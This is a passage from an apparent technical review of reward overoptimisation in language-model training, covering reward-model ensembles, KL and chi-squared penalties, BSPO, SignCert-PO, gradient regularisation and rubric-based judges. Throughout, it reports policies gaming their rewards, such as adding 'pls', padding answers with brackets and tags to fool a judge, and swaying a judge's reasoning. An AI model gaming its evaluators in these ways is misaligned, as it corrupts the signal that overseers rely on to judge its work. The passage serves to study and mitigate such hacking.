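| 0.2 | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for samples of people who resemble one another. By this formula, five models with a correlation of 0.2 are more useful than any number with a correlation of 0.5. This helps explain why Coste and colleagues gained so little from adding a fifth member, and why varying the pretraining was worth the effort.

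Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion about the trained policy. They assume that training finds the best policy for a given KL penalty, and that the ensemble's J reward models are independent draws from one training procedure. As J grows, the policy's true reward approaches what it would be if the policy had trained on the average score that the procedure produces, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√J. If that average score is biased, a larger ensemble brings the policy closer to the biased result. The constant in front of 1/√J can grow exponentially as the KL penalty weakens, so the guarantee is least useful in runs that move the policy far from its starting point.

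### Why agreement is weak evidence

Afrin and Shihab prove that agreement among the members' scores is not enough to show that a score is reliable. Suppose five reward models all give a response a score of 3. Its true quality may be 3, or it may be 1 with every model overrating it by 2, and the scores would be the same either way.

In the general proof, each score is the sum of quality and error, plus a constant for each model and prompt that does not affect the argument. Adding to the quality any function of the response that averages zero over the possible responses, and subtracting the same function from every model's error, leaves all the scores unchanged. Every quantity calculated from the scores, including their variance, is therefore unchanged too. Only outside information about quality, or an extra assumption about how the errors arise, can distinguish the two cases.

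A variance penalty therefore discourages responses on which the members disagree but does nothing about errors they share. Afrin and Shihab show that, if the members have the same constant for each prompt, the expected variance among the scores and the variance of the mean's error add up to σ². With five models and ρ = 0.5, these are 0.4σ² and 0.6σ². If ρ rises to 0.9 and σ² stays the same, the disagreement falls to 0.08σ² and the error in the mean rises to 0.92σ², so the ensemble looks more certain even though it is less reliable.

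### How far a search can exploit the remaining error

The variance describes a typical response, but optimisation selects unusual ones. Afrin and Shihab analyse a search that draws K responses and keeps the one with the highest mean score. They assume that the mean's error has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance v. The expected value of the largest of the K errors is then at most √(2v log K), by an argument much like the one Aouad and colleagues used for the KL budget. Apart from a constant for each prompt, the mean score therefore overstates the chosen response's quality by at most this much on average. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most twice this bound.

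The bound grows with the square root of log K, so going from 16 candidates to 65,536 only doubles it. This slow growth also limits what an ensemble can achieve, because a modest reduction in v offsets only a modest increase in log K. With σ = 1, a single model's bound is 2.35 for 16 candidates. Five models with ρ = 0.5 reach that bound at about 100 candidates, and an unlimited number reach it at 256. For large K, the KL divergence of best-of-K is close to log K − 1, so on this bound five such models allow roughly two-thirds more optimisation than one.

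Long training runs are probably worse than this. When a search adapts to earlier scores, the bound holds only if the errors stay centred on zero, with the same limit on their tails, after each adaptation. Training moves a policy towards responses the ensemble overrates, so the errors on later responses are likely to be well above zero. Afrin and Shihab say that the result does not extend to training in which this condition fails.

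### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also measured how much real reward models have in common. In one audit, they had two small language models each write 32 responses per prompt, and compared a single reward model with four reward models from three families. They used a fifth model, from the Llama family, as the standard of quality.

| Policy | Worth of the four models | Overstatement, one model → four | Quality lost, one model → four |
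|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.56 | 1.19 → 0.80 | 1.80 → 1.62 |
| Qwen (0.5 billion parameters) | 1.49 | 1.27 → 0.69 | 1.72 → 1.45 |

The four models were equivalent to about one and a half independent models. The ensemble reduced the overstatement of scores by a third or more, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% to 16%. Much of its effect was to make the scores more accurate, without making the responses much better. Afrin and Shihab cite a similar finding that a panel of nine language-model judges was equivalent to about two independent judges.

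The figure of one and a half is uncertain, as Afrin and Shihab explain. They estimated each member's error by subtracting the Llama model's score, so any noise in that score appears in all four estimates and looks like a shared error, which would make the ensemble seem less useful than it is. If the Llama model instead shares some of the members' mistakes, the subtraction hides them and makes the ensemble seem more useful than it is. Using two outside standards with independent errors would remove the noise problem, but such standards are hard to find for open-ended work. When Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families, the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

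A second audit avoided this difficulty by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A model that rarely solved the problems made 32 attempts at each, and five reward models scored every attempt. On 120 test problems, the mean of the five scores picked a correct answer 10.0% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the attempts. The best single reward model picked one 7.5% of the time, and the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules 10.8%. None of these rules differed reliably from the mean. The ensemble beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Afrin and Shihab also tried to derive a guaranteed limit on the error from such measurements. The guarantee was correct but too loose to be useful, and they estimate that tightening it would take about 100,000 pairs of responses instead of the 80 they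 had.

Both audits only selected among finished responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a training run on the same kind of mathematics problem, with four evaluators from different families: the policy itself (a Qwen model) and fixed Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. The reward was the average log-probability the four gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. This average is fairly cautious, since one confident "no" lowers it a great deal. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator. Accuracy improved at first, but with further training it fell while the reward kept rising.

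That run is the most direct evidence against relying on ensembles in long training, because the ensemble's members came from different developers and were pretrained separately. But they were small general-purpose models answering a question, and none had been trained on human comparisons. Models built specifically as reward models might remain reliable for longer.

### Full ensembles and cheaper substitutes

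A full ensemble multiplies the memory and compute needed to run a reward model by the number of members. Five reward models with the architecture of DeepSeek-R1 would occupy about 6.7 terabytes at two bytes per parameter. A developer short of memory can load them one after another, but every response still has to pass through all five. Coste and colleagues note that an ensemble takes little compute compared with pretraining a larger reward model, as long as the members start from the same pretrained network.

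Researchers have found several ways for the reward models in an ensemble to share most of the network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) used one network with three output layers, so a single forward pass gives three scores. In reinforcement learning with a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, this design reached a gold score similar to that of three separate models and needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

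Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, also gave each member a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the shared network. If the shared network has M parameters, each output layer has L and each adapter has A, then k members need M + kL + kA parameters. For example, if the network has 7 billion parameters and each adapter has 20 million (invented sizes), five members need about 7.1 billion parameters instead of 35 billion. This saves much more memory than computation, because each adapter changes the network's internal states, so each member needs its own pass through the network.

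The evidence on substitutes for full ensembles is mixed. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) summarises research in which adapters helped about as much as full ensembles in best-of-n sampling, while separate output layers helped little. It also describes a criticism that ordinary adapters end up too similar, which led other researchers to add a training term that pushes them apart.

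Merging removes the extra computation needed for scoring. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) copy some of a language model's layers into eight "experts". One expert processes every token, and a router sends each token to a few of the other seven. After training on preferences, they merge the eight into one by a weighted average, giving the expert that processed every token a weight of 75%. They measure the computing resources required by each method with a 1.1-billion-parameter model.

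| Reward model | Training time | Time to score a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | About 1 hour | 382 ms |
| Four-model ensemble | About 4 hours | 1,544 ms |
| Eight experts, not merged | About 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| UMM-RM (experts merged) | About 2 hours | 382 ms |

Scoring is only one part of a training run, so an ensemble that takes four times as long to score responses does not make the run four times as long.

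In 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the two stronger versions of UMM-RM generally reached higher gold scores than four-model ensembles and a WARM-style average of three networks. The gold score still declined after its peak. When a language model compared the final policies' responses, the policy trained with the best version won 22.0% of comparisons against the one trained with the mean of four models, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. The policy trained with the next best version lost more often than it won. All these reward models were weak, and the best version of UMM-RM agreed with human preferences on 58% to 61% of held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The gold model had trained on the same preference data as the others, so it could easily have missed errors they all shared.

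Separate output layers, adapters, WARM and UMM-RM all start from one pretrained network, which saves money but gives up the variety in pretraining that helped most in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues. A developer could instead merge several reward models within each of two or three families and average the scores across families, which would require two or three passes per response. None of these studies tested that combination.

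## The case for conservative objectives

Retraining and ensembles are meant to give the policy a better reward model. A conservative objective leaves the reward model's errors in place and changes the training goal so that the policy gains less by exploiting them. The worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules do this with several reward models, but most conservative objectives need only one. They also need no new labels, so a developer can easily add one to an existing run.

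### The KL penalty

The most common conservative objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

objective = average score − β × KL divergence from the starting policy

The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form:

new probability = starting probability × exp(score ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. The proof that this policy is the best one starts by rearranging the formula to express the score as β log Z plus β times the log ratio of the new to the starting probabilities. Putting that into the objective shows that any policy achieves β log Z minus β times its KL divergence from the policy in the formula. A KL divergence is never negative, so no policy can do better than β log Z, and the policy in the formula achieves this because its divergence from itself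 is zero.

The exponential makes the penalty fragile. Suppose a policy almost always answers a prompt sensibly, and every sensible response scores 0. Once in a million times, it writes a strange response that is no better, but the reward model scores it 1.

| β | Weight of the strange response relative to the rest | Its share of the best policy's responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.07 | 1.6 | 62% |
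| 0.05 | 485 | 99.8% |

Halving β makes the strange response go from rare to nearly universal. The safe value of β depends on the size of the error and on how rare the response was at the start, and a developer knows neither. The KL divergence also gives little warning. A policy that always writes the strange response is only 13.8 nats (the natural logarithm of a million) from the starting policy, about as far as one of the final policies that Stiennon and colleagues trained.

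Training may never reach the policy in the formula, because it can reinforce only responses that the current policy generates. With 16 responses per prompt, a one-in-a-million response will almost never appear. But the policy can approach such a response in stages, for instance by learning to add one "pls" before three.

### Whether the penalty does more than stopping early

Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked much like stopping early. A run with a stronger penalty settled sooner, and its gold score matched that of a run without a penalty at the same distance from the starting policy. The penalty raised the proxy score at each distance but not the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. They therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

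They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, PPO, already limits how far each update can move the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they did not know why.

A more recent experiment suggests that the penalty does more than substitute for early stopping. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to follow instructions and stopped every run early based on its win rate against reference responses, as judged by GPT-4.1 Nano. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons without a penalty and 52.8% with one. Two smaller models improved by 4 and 6 percentage points. If the penalty were only a substitute for early stopping, it should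 have added little to these runs. The algorithm, models and judge all differ from those of Gao and colleagues, so the question is still open.

Even a penalty that only mimics early stopping is useful, because the run settles without anyone having to halt it at the right step. But someone still has to choose β, and both teams needed a gold reward or a judge to find out which value worked.

The penalty also limits how much the policy can learn. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo therefore dropped it on tasks with rule-based rewards. DeepSeek kept a very weak one. These choices are weak evidence for doing the same on tasks with learned rewards, where removing the penalty is riskier.

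### When the penalty cannot work

Kwa and colleagues prove that for some kinds of error, no KL penalty is strong enough. If the reward model's scores have a heavy tail under the starting policy, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy.

The construction is simple. Take all the responses that score above a high threshold t, and raise their total probability to c/t for some constant c. They make up a fraction c/t of responses and each scores more than t, so they add at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is at most about

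(c/t) × log(1 ÷ original probability of scoring above t)

With a heavy tail, this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises. Suppose the chance of scoring above t is 1/t³, and take c = 10. With t = 1,000, the policy produces extreme responses 1% of the time, which raises the average score by about 15 at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, it produces them once in every 100,000 responses, and the average score still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, the logarithm equals t, so the bound stays at c however high the threshold is.

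The theorem assumes that the average score under the starting policy is finite and that the reward depends only on the finished text, as it does in ordinary language model training. If true quality has a light tail, a policy this close to the starting policy must have nearly the same average quality, so the enormous score comes with no real improvement. This holds even if the errors depend on quality.

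With light tails, quality can keep growing as the penalty weakens, as it does under threshold selection, but only if error and quality are independent. It is not enough for errors to average zero at every level of quality. In one counterexample, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exact except on responses of middling quality, where it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling responses with large positive errors, so selecting for high scores eventually gives no gain in quality.

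The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from open reward models and also searched directly for token sequences that one of the models would score very highly. The highest-scoring sequence they found was only about 2 points above typical text, and it was extremely improbable under the chat model they used as a starting policy. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the starting policy and gain about 0.02 in average score. When a reward model's errors depend on the kind of response, as they probably did in the failures measured so far, the KL penalty comes with no guarantee.

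### Scoring unfamiliar responses pessimistically

A developer can instead lower a response's score more when the data leave its quality more uncertain. To do this, the developer takes every reward function that fits the comparisons about as well as the best one does, and scores a policy using the function that gives it the lowest score. Suppose the data put response A's quality between 0.9 and 1.1 and response B's between 0.4 and 2.2. A policy that follows the central estimates picks B, at 1.3 against 1.0. A pessimistic policy picks A, because A's lower bound is 0.9 and B's is 0.4.

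*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu et al., 2023) proves that a policy based on the ordinary reward estimate can fail, while one based on the pessimistic estimate is close to the best achievable, provided the comparisons cover the responses a good policy would give. The proof applies to reward models that are linear in a known set of features, for which the range of plausible rewards is easy to calculate. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) points out that the proof does not carry over directly to large language models, and that most similar algorithms either need unrealistic assumptions or cannot be run as the theory requires.

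### Replacing KL with chi-squared

Huang and colleagues get a similar effect from a different penalty. For each response, take the ratio of its new probability to its starting probability. The chi-squared divergence is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the starting policy's responses. It measures how far a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate as the policy moves. The average error on the new policy's responses equals the average of ratio × error on the starting policy's responses. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the root mean square of the ratio times the root mean square of the error:

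average error after training ≤ √(1 + 2χ²) × root-mean-square error before training

In the earlier example, the reward model is wrong by 1 on one response in a million, so its root-mean-square error is 0.001 and an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal it. For a policy that always writes the strange response, χ² is about 500,000 and the square root in the bound is 1,000. The bound is therefore 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, which equals the error the policy exploits. The same policy has an unremarkable KL divergence of 13.8.

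Huang and colleagues add the chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If scores span a range of R, the best policy under the combined penalty can multiply a response's probability by at most roughly 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. With β = 0.05, the strange response goes from one in a million to about 18 in a million, instead of making up most of the policy's output.

Changing one line of direct preference optimization (DPO) makes its objective conservative. In a test of this change, GPT-4o judged how often a 1-billion-parameter model's summaries of Reddit posts beat a baseline.

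| β | Passes through the data | DPO | Chi-squared version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

The chi-squared penalty makes a badly chosen β or an overlong run much less harmful. It does not clearly produce a better policy, since the best results in the two columns, 55.8% and 56.5%, are within the margin of error. The rows also do not compare penalties of equal strength, because the same β kept the policy considerably closer to its starting point under the chi-squared version. At β = 0.05, the chi-squared version still lost 8 points between the second and fourth passes.

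### A guarantee that runs out

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the chi-squared penalty by another route and use it in reinforcement learning. They suppose only that the proxy reward has a correlation of r with true quality on the starting policy's responses. Measuring both gains in standard deviations under the starting policy, they prove that

gain in quality ≥ (1/r) × (gain in score − √((1 − r²)χ²))

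The paper defines χ² without the factor of one half, so it is twice the quantity above. If r is 0.6, the score rises by 2 and χ² is 4, then quality must rise by at least 0.67. A developer can calculate every term on the right-hand side of the bound except r, which makes it more useful than most theoretical results.

However, the guarantee weakens quickly as the policy moves away from its starting point. The KL divergence is at most log(1 + χ²), so a policy at a distance of 14 nats has a χ² of at least 1.2 million. With r = 0.6, its score would have to rise by about 880 standard deviations before the formula guaranteed any improvement. Quality may well improve at that distance, but this theorem cannot show it, and long reinforcement learning runs go even further.

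Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and measured its quality with a larger one. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, while the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but their gains over the starting policy were modest. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the variation between repeated runs with the KL penalty.

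The same study found a much larger effect in simulated tasks with many steps, including one in which a policy gives insulin to patients with diabetes. A policy can keep every dose close to what the starting policy would give and still, over time, take a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Training with a penalty on the difference between doses did not improve on the starting policy. Penalising the difference between the situations the two policies lead to, such as the glucose levels reached, closed most of the gap to a policy trained on the true reward. The two kinds of penalty are identical for a model that writes one response to one prompt, but Laidlaw and colleagues expect them to differ for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

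### Limiting the reward or the vocabulary

Some rewards add up several components, each with its own reward model. In Constrained PPO, which Moskovitz and colleagues proposed in 2023, each component has a threshold beyond which a higher score stops being useful. Training keeps the policy from passing any threshold and keeps its KL divergence small. Such a cap removes the incentive to push one component to an extreme, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tail failure.

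The developer needs some measure of true quality to locate the thresholds, and a policy gets no extra reward for a real improvement above a threshold. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. If its reward stops changing beyond a certain profit or loss, the agent has no more reason to avoid a ruinous trade than a merely bad one.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* that caps and KL penalties don't account for where the reward model is reliable. A policy can be far from its starting point and still produce responses much like those in the reward model's training data. Their method, BSPO, restricts the policy to such responses.

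In BSPO, Dai and colleagues add a second output to the reward model that predicts the next token in the model's training texts. A token counts as supported if this output assigns it some probability in its context. During reinforcement learning, a separate value function predicts how much reward will follow each token. BSPO sets this value to the lowest possible level for unsupported tokens and leaves it unchanged for supported ones. Dai and colleagues prove that, in theory, the policy then improves steadily until it is the best one that uses only supported tokens.

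The BSPO paper tested whether support predicts reliability by pairing responses from throughout training with the starting policy's responses to the same prompts. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of pairs when the responses were fully supported, but on only 58.1% when they contained unsupported tokens, and such responses became more common as training continued. This is good evidence that the distinction matters. But the reward model still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the fully supported pairs, and BSPO does nothing about those errors. For example, Reddit users do write "pls", so the word might well count as supported for a reward model trained on Reddit summaries.

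### Discounting scores that a small change would reverse

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that reward hacking often occurs when a bad response's advantage has the wrong sign, so the update makes that response more likely. Their method, SignCert-PO, gives less weight to responses whose advantage sign is easy to flip.

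The last layer of a reward model multiplies a list of features h, which the rest of the network computes from the text, by a list of weights w. In a variant of GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a response is therefore w · (h − h̄), where h̄ is the average of the features over the group. Changing the weights by an amount of length ε can change the advantage by at most ε times the length of h − h̄. The smallest change that flips the sign is

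Δ = |advantage| ÷ length of (h − h̄)

SignCert-PO multiplies each advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.2, but the first has features at a distance of 1 from the group's average and the second at a distance of 8. Their values of Δ are 0.2 and 0.025. With ε = 0.05, the multipliers are 0.75 and −1, so the update promotes the first response a little less than usual and discourages the second, because its advantage is too small for a response so unlike the others.

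Ono and colleagues compared this with other cautious methods on Reddit summaries and on general instructions. The table shows how often a gold model rated the trained policy's response above a reference response. AdvPO, an earlier method, lowers rewards according to an uncertainty estimate from the reward model's last layer.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
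|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| KL penalty only | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Uncertainty-weighted ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

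SignCert-PO did best in five of the six columns and added almost nothing to the time per step. With the smallest model, its final gold score was higher than the peak under the KL penalty alone, which came at about 100 nats, so stopping the KL-penalized run early would not have matched it. SignCert-PO's advantage shrank as the number of comparisons used to train the reward model grew.

SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty. When Ono and colleagues reduced the penalty's weight from 0.01 to 0.001, the gold score collapsed with or without the method. They also used the gold model's scores to choose every method's settings, which a developer on a real task could not do as freely. The method detects only advantages whose sign is doubtful, so if a reward model has firmly learned to overrate some feature, a response with that feature gets a large advantage, a large Δ and nearly full weight.

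### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that a hacked reward is often a sharp peak. A judge might give full marks to a wrong answer with one particular arrangement of brackets, but much lower marks to the same answer with slightly different formatting. A good answer usually stays good when its wording changes a little. Training should therefore prefer high scores that remain high after small changes to the policy.

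The gradient measures how the average score responds to a small change in each of the policy's parameters, and it tends to be large around a sharp peak. Gradient regularisation penalises this by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the objective. To estimate the penalty's effect without much computation, the algorithm computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again on the same responses and compares the two. In one experiment, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

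On the instruction-following task described earlier, the 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons when trained with gradient regularisation and no KL penalty, against 52.8% with the KL penalty. The gains for the smaller models were under 2 points. The difference was greater on school mathematics problems when a small language model judged the answers. With neither method, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and tags, and its real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. Accuracy reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation.

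The same idea may explain why it can help to replace the KL penalty's reference copy during a run, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps. In theory, replacing the copy only weakens the penalty. If each round between replacements reaches its best policy, it multiplies probabilities by exp(score/β), so two rounds at β = 0.1 produce the same policy as one round at β = 0.05. In the earlier example, the second round would raise the probability of the strange response from 2% to 99.8%.

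Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to write summaries. It won 78.1% of comparisons when they regularly replaced the reference and 62.2% when they kept it fixed. With a fixed reference, no weaker penalty did as well as regular replacement. They found that late in each round, after the score had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's responses. Replacing the reference made no difference with one of the Qwen models.

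Their theory assumes that true quality changes smoothly as a response changes, which is doubtful for calculations, where one wrong digit can ruin the answer. It also covers only errors that form sharp peaks in the reward. A reward model that overrates every confident, neatly formatted answer has a broad plateau of undeserved reward, and gradient regularisation could steer the policy towards it. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not see it happen. The habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found in every ensemble, such as writing answers as lists, look more like plateaus than peaks.

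### What caution costs

Penalties that tie a policy to its starting point limit high-scoring responses whether or not they deserve their scores. If the one-in-a-million response in the earlier example had deserved its higher score, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 would still have limited it to 2% of responses, and the combined chi-squared penalty with β = 0.05 would have limited it to 18 in a million.

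Correct responses can easily be that rare. If a task takes twenty steps, and the starting policy gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. Long training is meant to make such successes common. R1-Zero's habit of reconsidering its work became common only late in its run, and a penalty strong enough to keep the policy near its starting point might have prevented it.

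More data justifies moving only slightly further from the starting policy. Under the KL budget that Aouad and colleagues recommend, ten times as many comparisons justify an extra 2.3 nats. That is just enough to make a response the norm if it was ten times rarer at the start than the smaller budget would allow. The guarantee that Huang and colleagues prove for their method has a similar limitation. The number of comparisons needed to match a target policy grows in proportion to how much more often that policy gives its responses than the starting policy does. If the target policy always gives a response that the starting policy gives one time in a million, that factor is a million.

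Experiments by Ono and colleagues suggest that conservative objectives can limit how much a policy improves. On summaries by the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the KL penalty alone reached 89.9%, the uncertainty-weighted ensemble 81.8%, and BSPO 63.1%. The exact gaps mean little, because the ensemble and BSPO figures come from single runs and the ensemble used smaller reward models to keep the total size equal. But the reward model in this case was good enough for a less restrained policy to keep improving, and the extra caution seems to have held the other two policies back.

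Gradient regularisation should be less restrictive in this respect, because it does not tie the policy to its starting point and would let a rare response become common as long as similar responses also score well. But Ackermann and colleagues trained their instruction-following models for at most 1,000 steps, about a tenth of the length of R1-Zero's run, and none of these models had more than 3 billion parameters.

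## The case for judges that apply written criteria

A conservative objective limits how much a policy can gain from a bad reward model. Other researchers would rather replace the reward model, because they see its single, unexplained score as the weakness. A score of 2.3 doesn't show whether a response gave good advice or just added "pls". A judge evaluates the response in words before giving a verdict, and developers often give it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for that prompt. If the judge has to decide whether a response meets each criterion, padding and pleading should not raise the score unless a criterion rewards them.

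The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) argues that rubrics are valuable mainly because they make implicit standards explicit. It also warns that a rubric that omits an important requirement can produce a misleading reward, even if the judge's explanation is fluent.

### Turning criteria into a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turn the judge's verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1. For each criterion, the judge returns g = 1 if it holds for the response and g = 0 if it does not. Criteria with a positive weight w describe things the response should do, and criteria with a negative weight describe faults. Then

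reward = [sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria] ÷ sum of |w| over all criteria

Suppose someone asks for advice on requesting a pay rise, and the rubric has three criteria (the rubric and responses are invented).

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises collecting evidence of achievements and of comparable salaries | 5 | Covers both | Covers achievements only |
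| Suggests what to do if the answer is no | 3 | Does not | Does |
| Includes an invented statistic | −2 | Does not | Does |

Response A earns (5 + 0 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7, and B earns (0 + 3 + 0) ÷ 10 = 0.3. If a lenient judge credits B with the first criterion, B's reward rises to 0.8, and training favors the response with the invented statistic. The rubric can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes. If A misstated employment law, it would still earn 0.7, because no criterion covers that.

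### A judge that writes its own criteria

Experts cannot write a rubric for every prompt in a large training run. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own criteria. GRM stands for generative reward model, a model that writes text from which a program extracts a score. DeepSeek-GRM writes principles suited to each prompt, critiques the responses against them and gives each response a score from 1 to 10.

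Good principles help, but an ordinary language model doesn't reliably write them. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, the open model Gemma 2 picked the better response 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that had led GPT-4o to correct verdicts. GPT-4o did not improve when it used its own unfiltered principles.

Liu and colleagues trained the judge to write better criteria. They first trained it to imitate evaluations that had reached the right verdict, then used reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward was 1 when the judge gave its highest score to the response marked as best in the preference data, and −1 otherwise. This reward can be computed automatically, but it measures agreement with labels that may be wrong.

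Running this kind of judge several times and adding up the scores can also improve accuracy. The judge writes different principles each time, so the total reflects more points of view, whereas an ordinary reward model gives the same text the same score every time. DeepSeek-GRM's average accuracy over several benchmarks rose from 69.9% with one evaluation to 71.0% with 32, and to 72.8% when a second model discarded the less reliable half of the 32.

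An ordinary reward model built from the same language model and compatible data reached 68.6%, so a single written evaluation was only slightly better. The ordinary model did much better on questions with verifiable answers, scoring 66.7% against 59.8%. More importantly for long runs, the responses in these benchmarks did not come from a policy trained against the judge. Liu and colleagues left using their judge in reinforcement learning to future work.

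### What developers use now

DeepSeek has since adopted the approach. It trained its R1 model briefly against ordinary reward models, but *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company no longer uses them for tasks that are hard to verify. It instead uses rubrics and a generative reward model. The policy itself serves as that reward model, so reinforcement learning trains one network both to respond and to judge. DeepSeek calls the resulting scores "highly robust" but gives no measurements to support this. It also says that the method needs few human annotations.

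A frozen reward model falls behind as the policy changes, while a policy used as its own judge gets better at judging as it trains. But the judge then shares all of the policy's blind spots, the extreme case of the correlated errors that weaken ensembles. If the network comes to overrate confident answers, only the human annotations can correct it.

The final DeepSeek-V4 models learn from specialist models rather than directly from the judge. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists, using reinforcement learning with rewards suited to each domain. It then trains a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on its own responses, a method known as on-policy distillation. This stage replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used in the previous version. The final model avoids a long run against a learned reward, but it can still pick up the specialists' bad habits.

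*Step 3.5 Flash* uses a judge that compares each response with a fixed reference and estimates the probability that the response is better. The judge lowers its estimate for excessive length, and responses with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language get no reward. For research reports, a separate judge decides whether the report satisfies, partly satisfies or fails each criterion in a rubric. Experts often disagreed with the middle verdict, so the three verdicts are converted into two.

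They also found that a judge can prefer the right response for a bad reason. While training their judge, they had another model look for such cases and reduce the judge's reward when it found one. In a test over 200 steps, this improved results by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark.

### Whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges that reason before giving a verdict with judges that give only the verdict. All the judges and policies had 4 billion parameters. The paper measures quality with a gold rating on the Elo scale, which is also used to rank chess players by their results.

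A policy trained against a reasoning judge with extra training in judging peaked at an Elo score of 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the step-460 version in about 85% of comparisons. A policy trained against the same kind of judge without the extra training was at 542 by that step, so the extra training no longer gave an advantage. Among the judges with extra training, the one that answered without reasoning produced the better policy, which peaked at 961.

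In a separate experiment with reasoning judges, the judge that was most accurate on fixed comparisons did not produce the best policy. The models are small and the ratings come from one set of comparisons, but the result fits one that Gupta and Joshi report. In their result, a policy hacked a neural check that wrote out its verdicts and did not hack one that only classified answers. One possible reason is that a persuasive response can influence a judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. The evidence so far does not support the idea that a judge is safer simply because it explains its verdicts.

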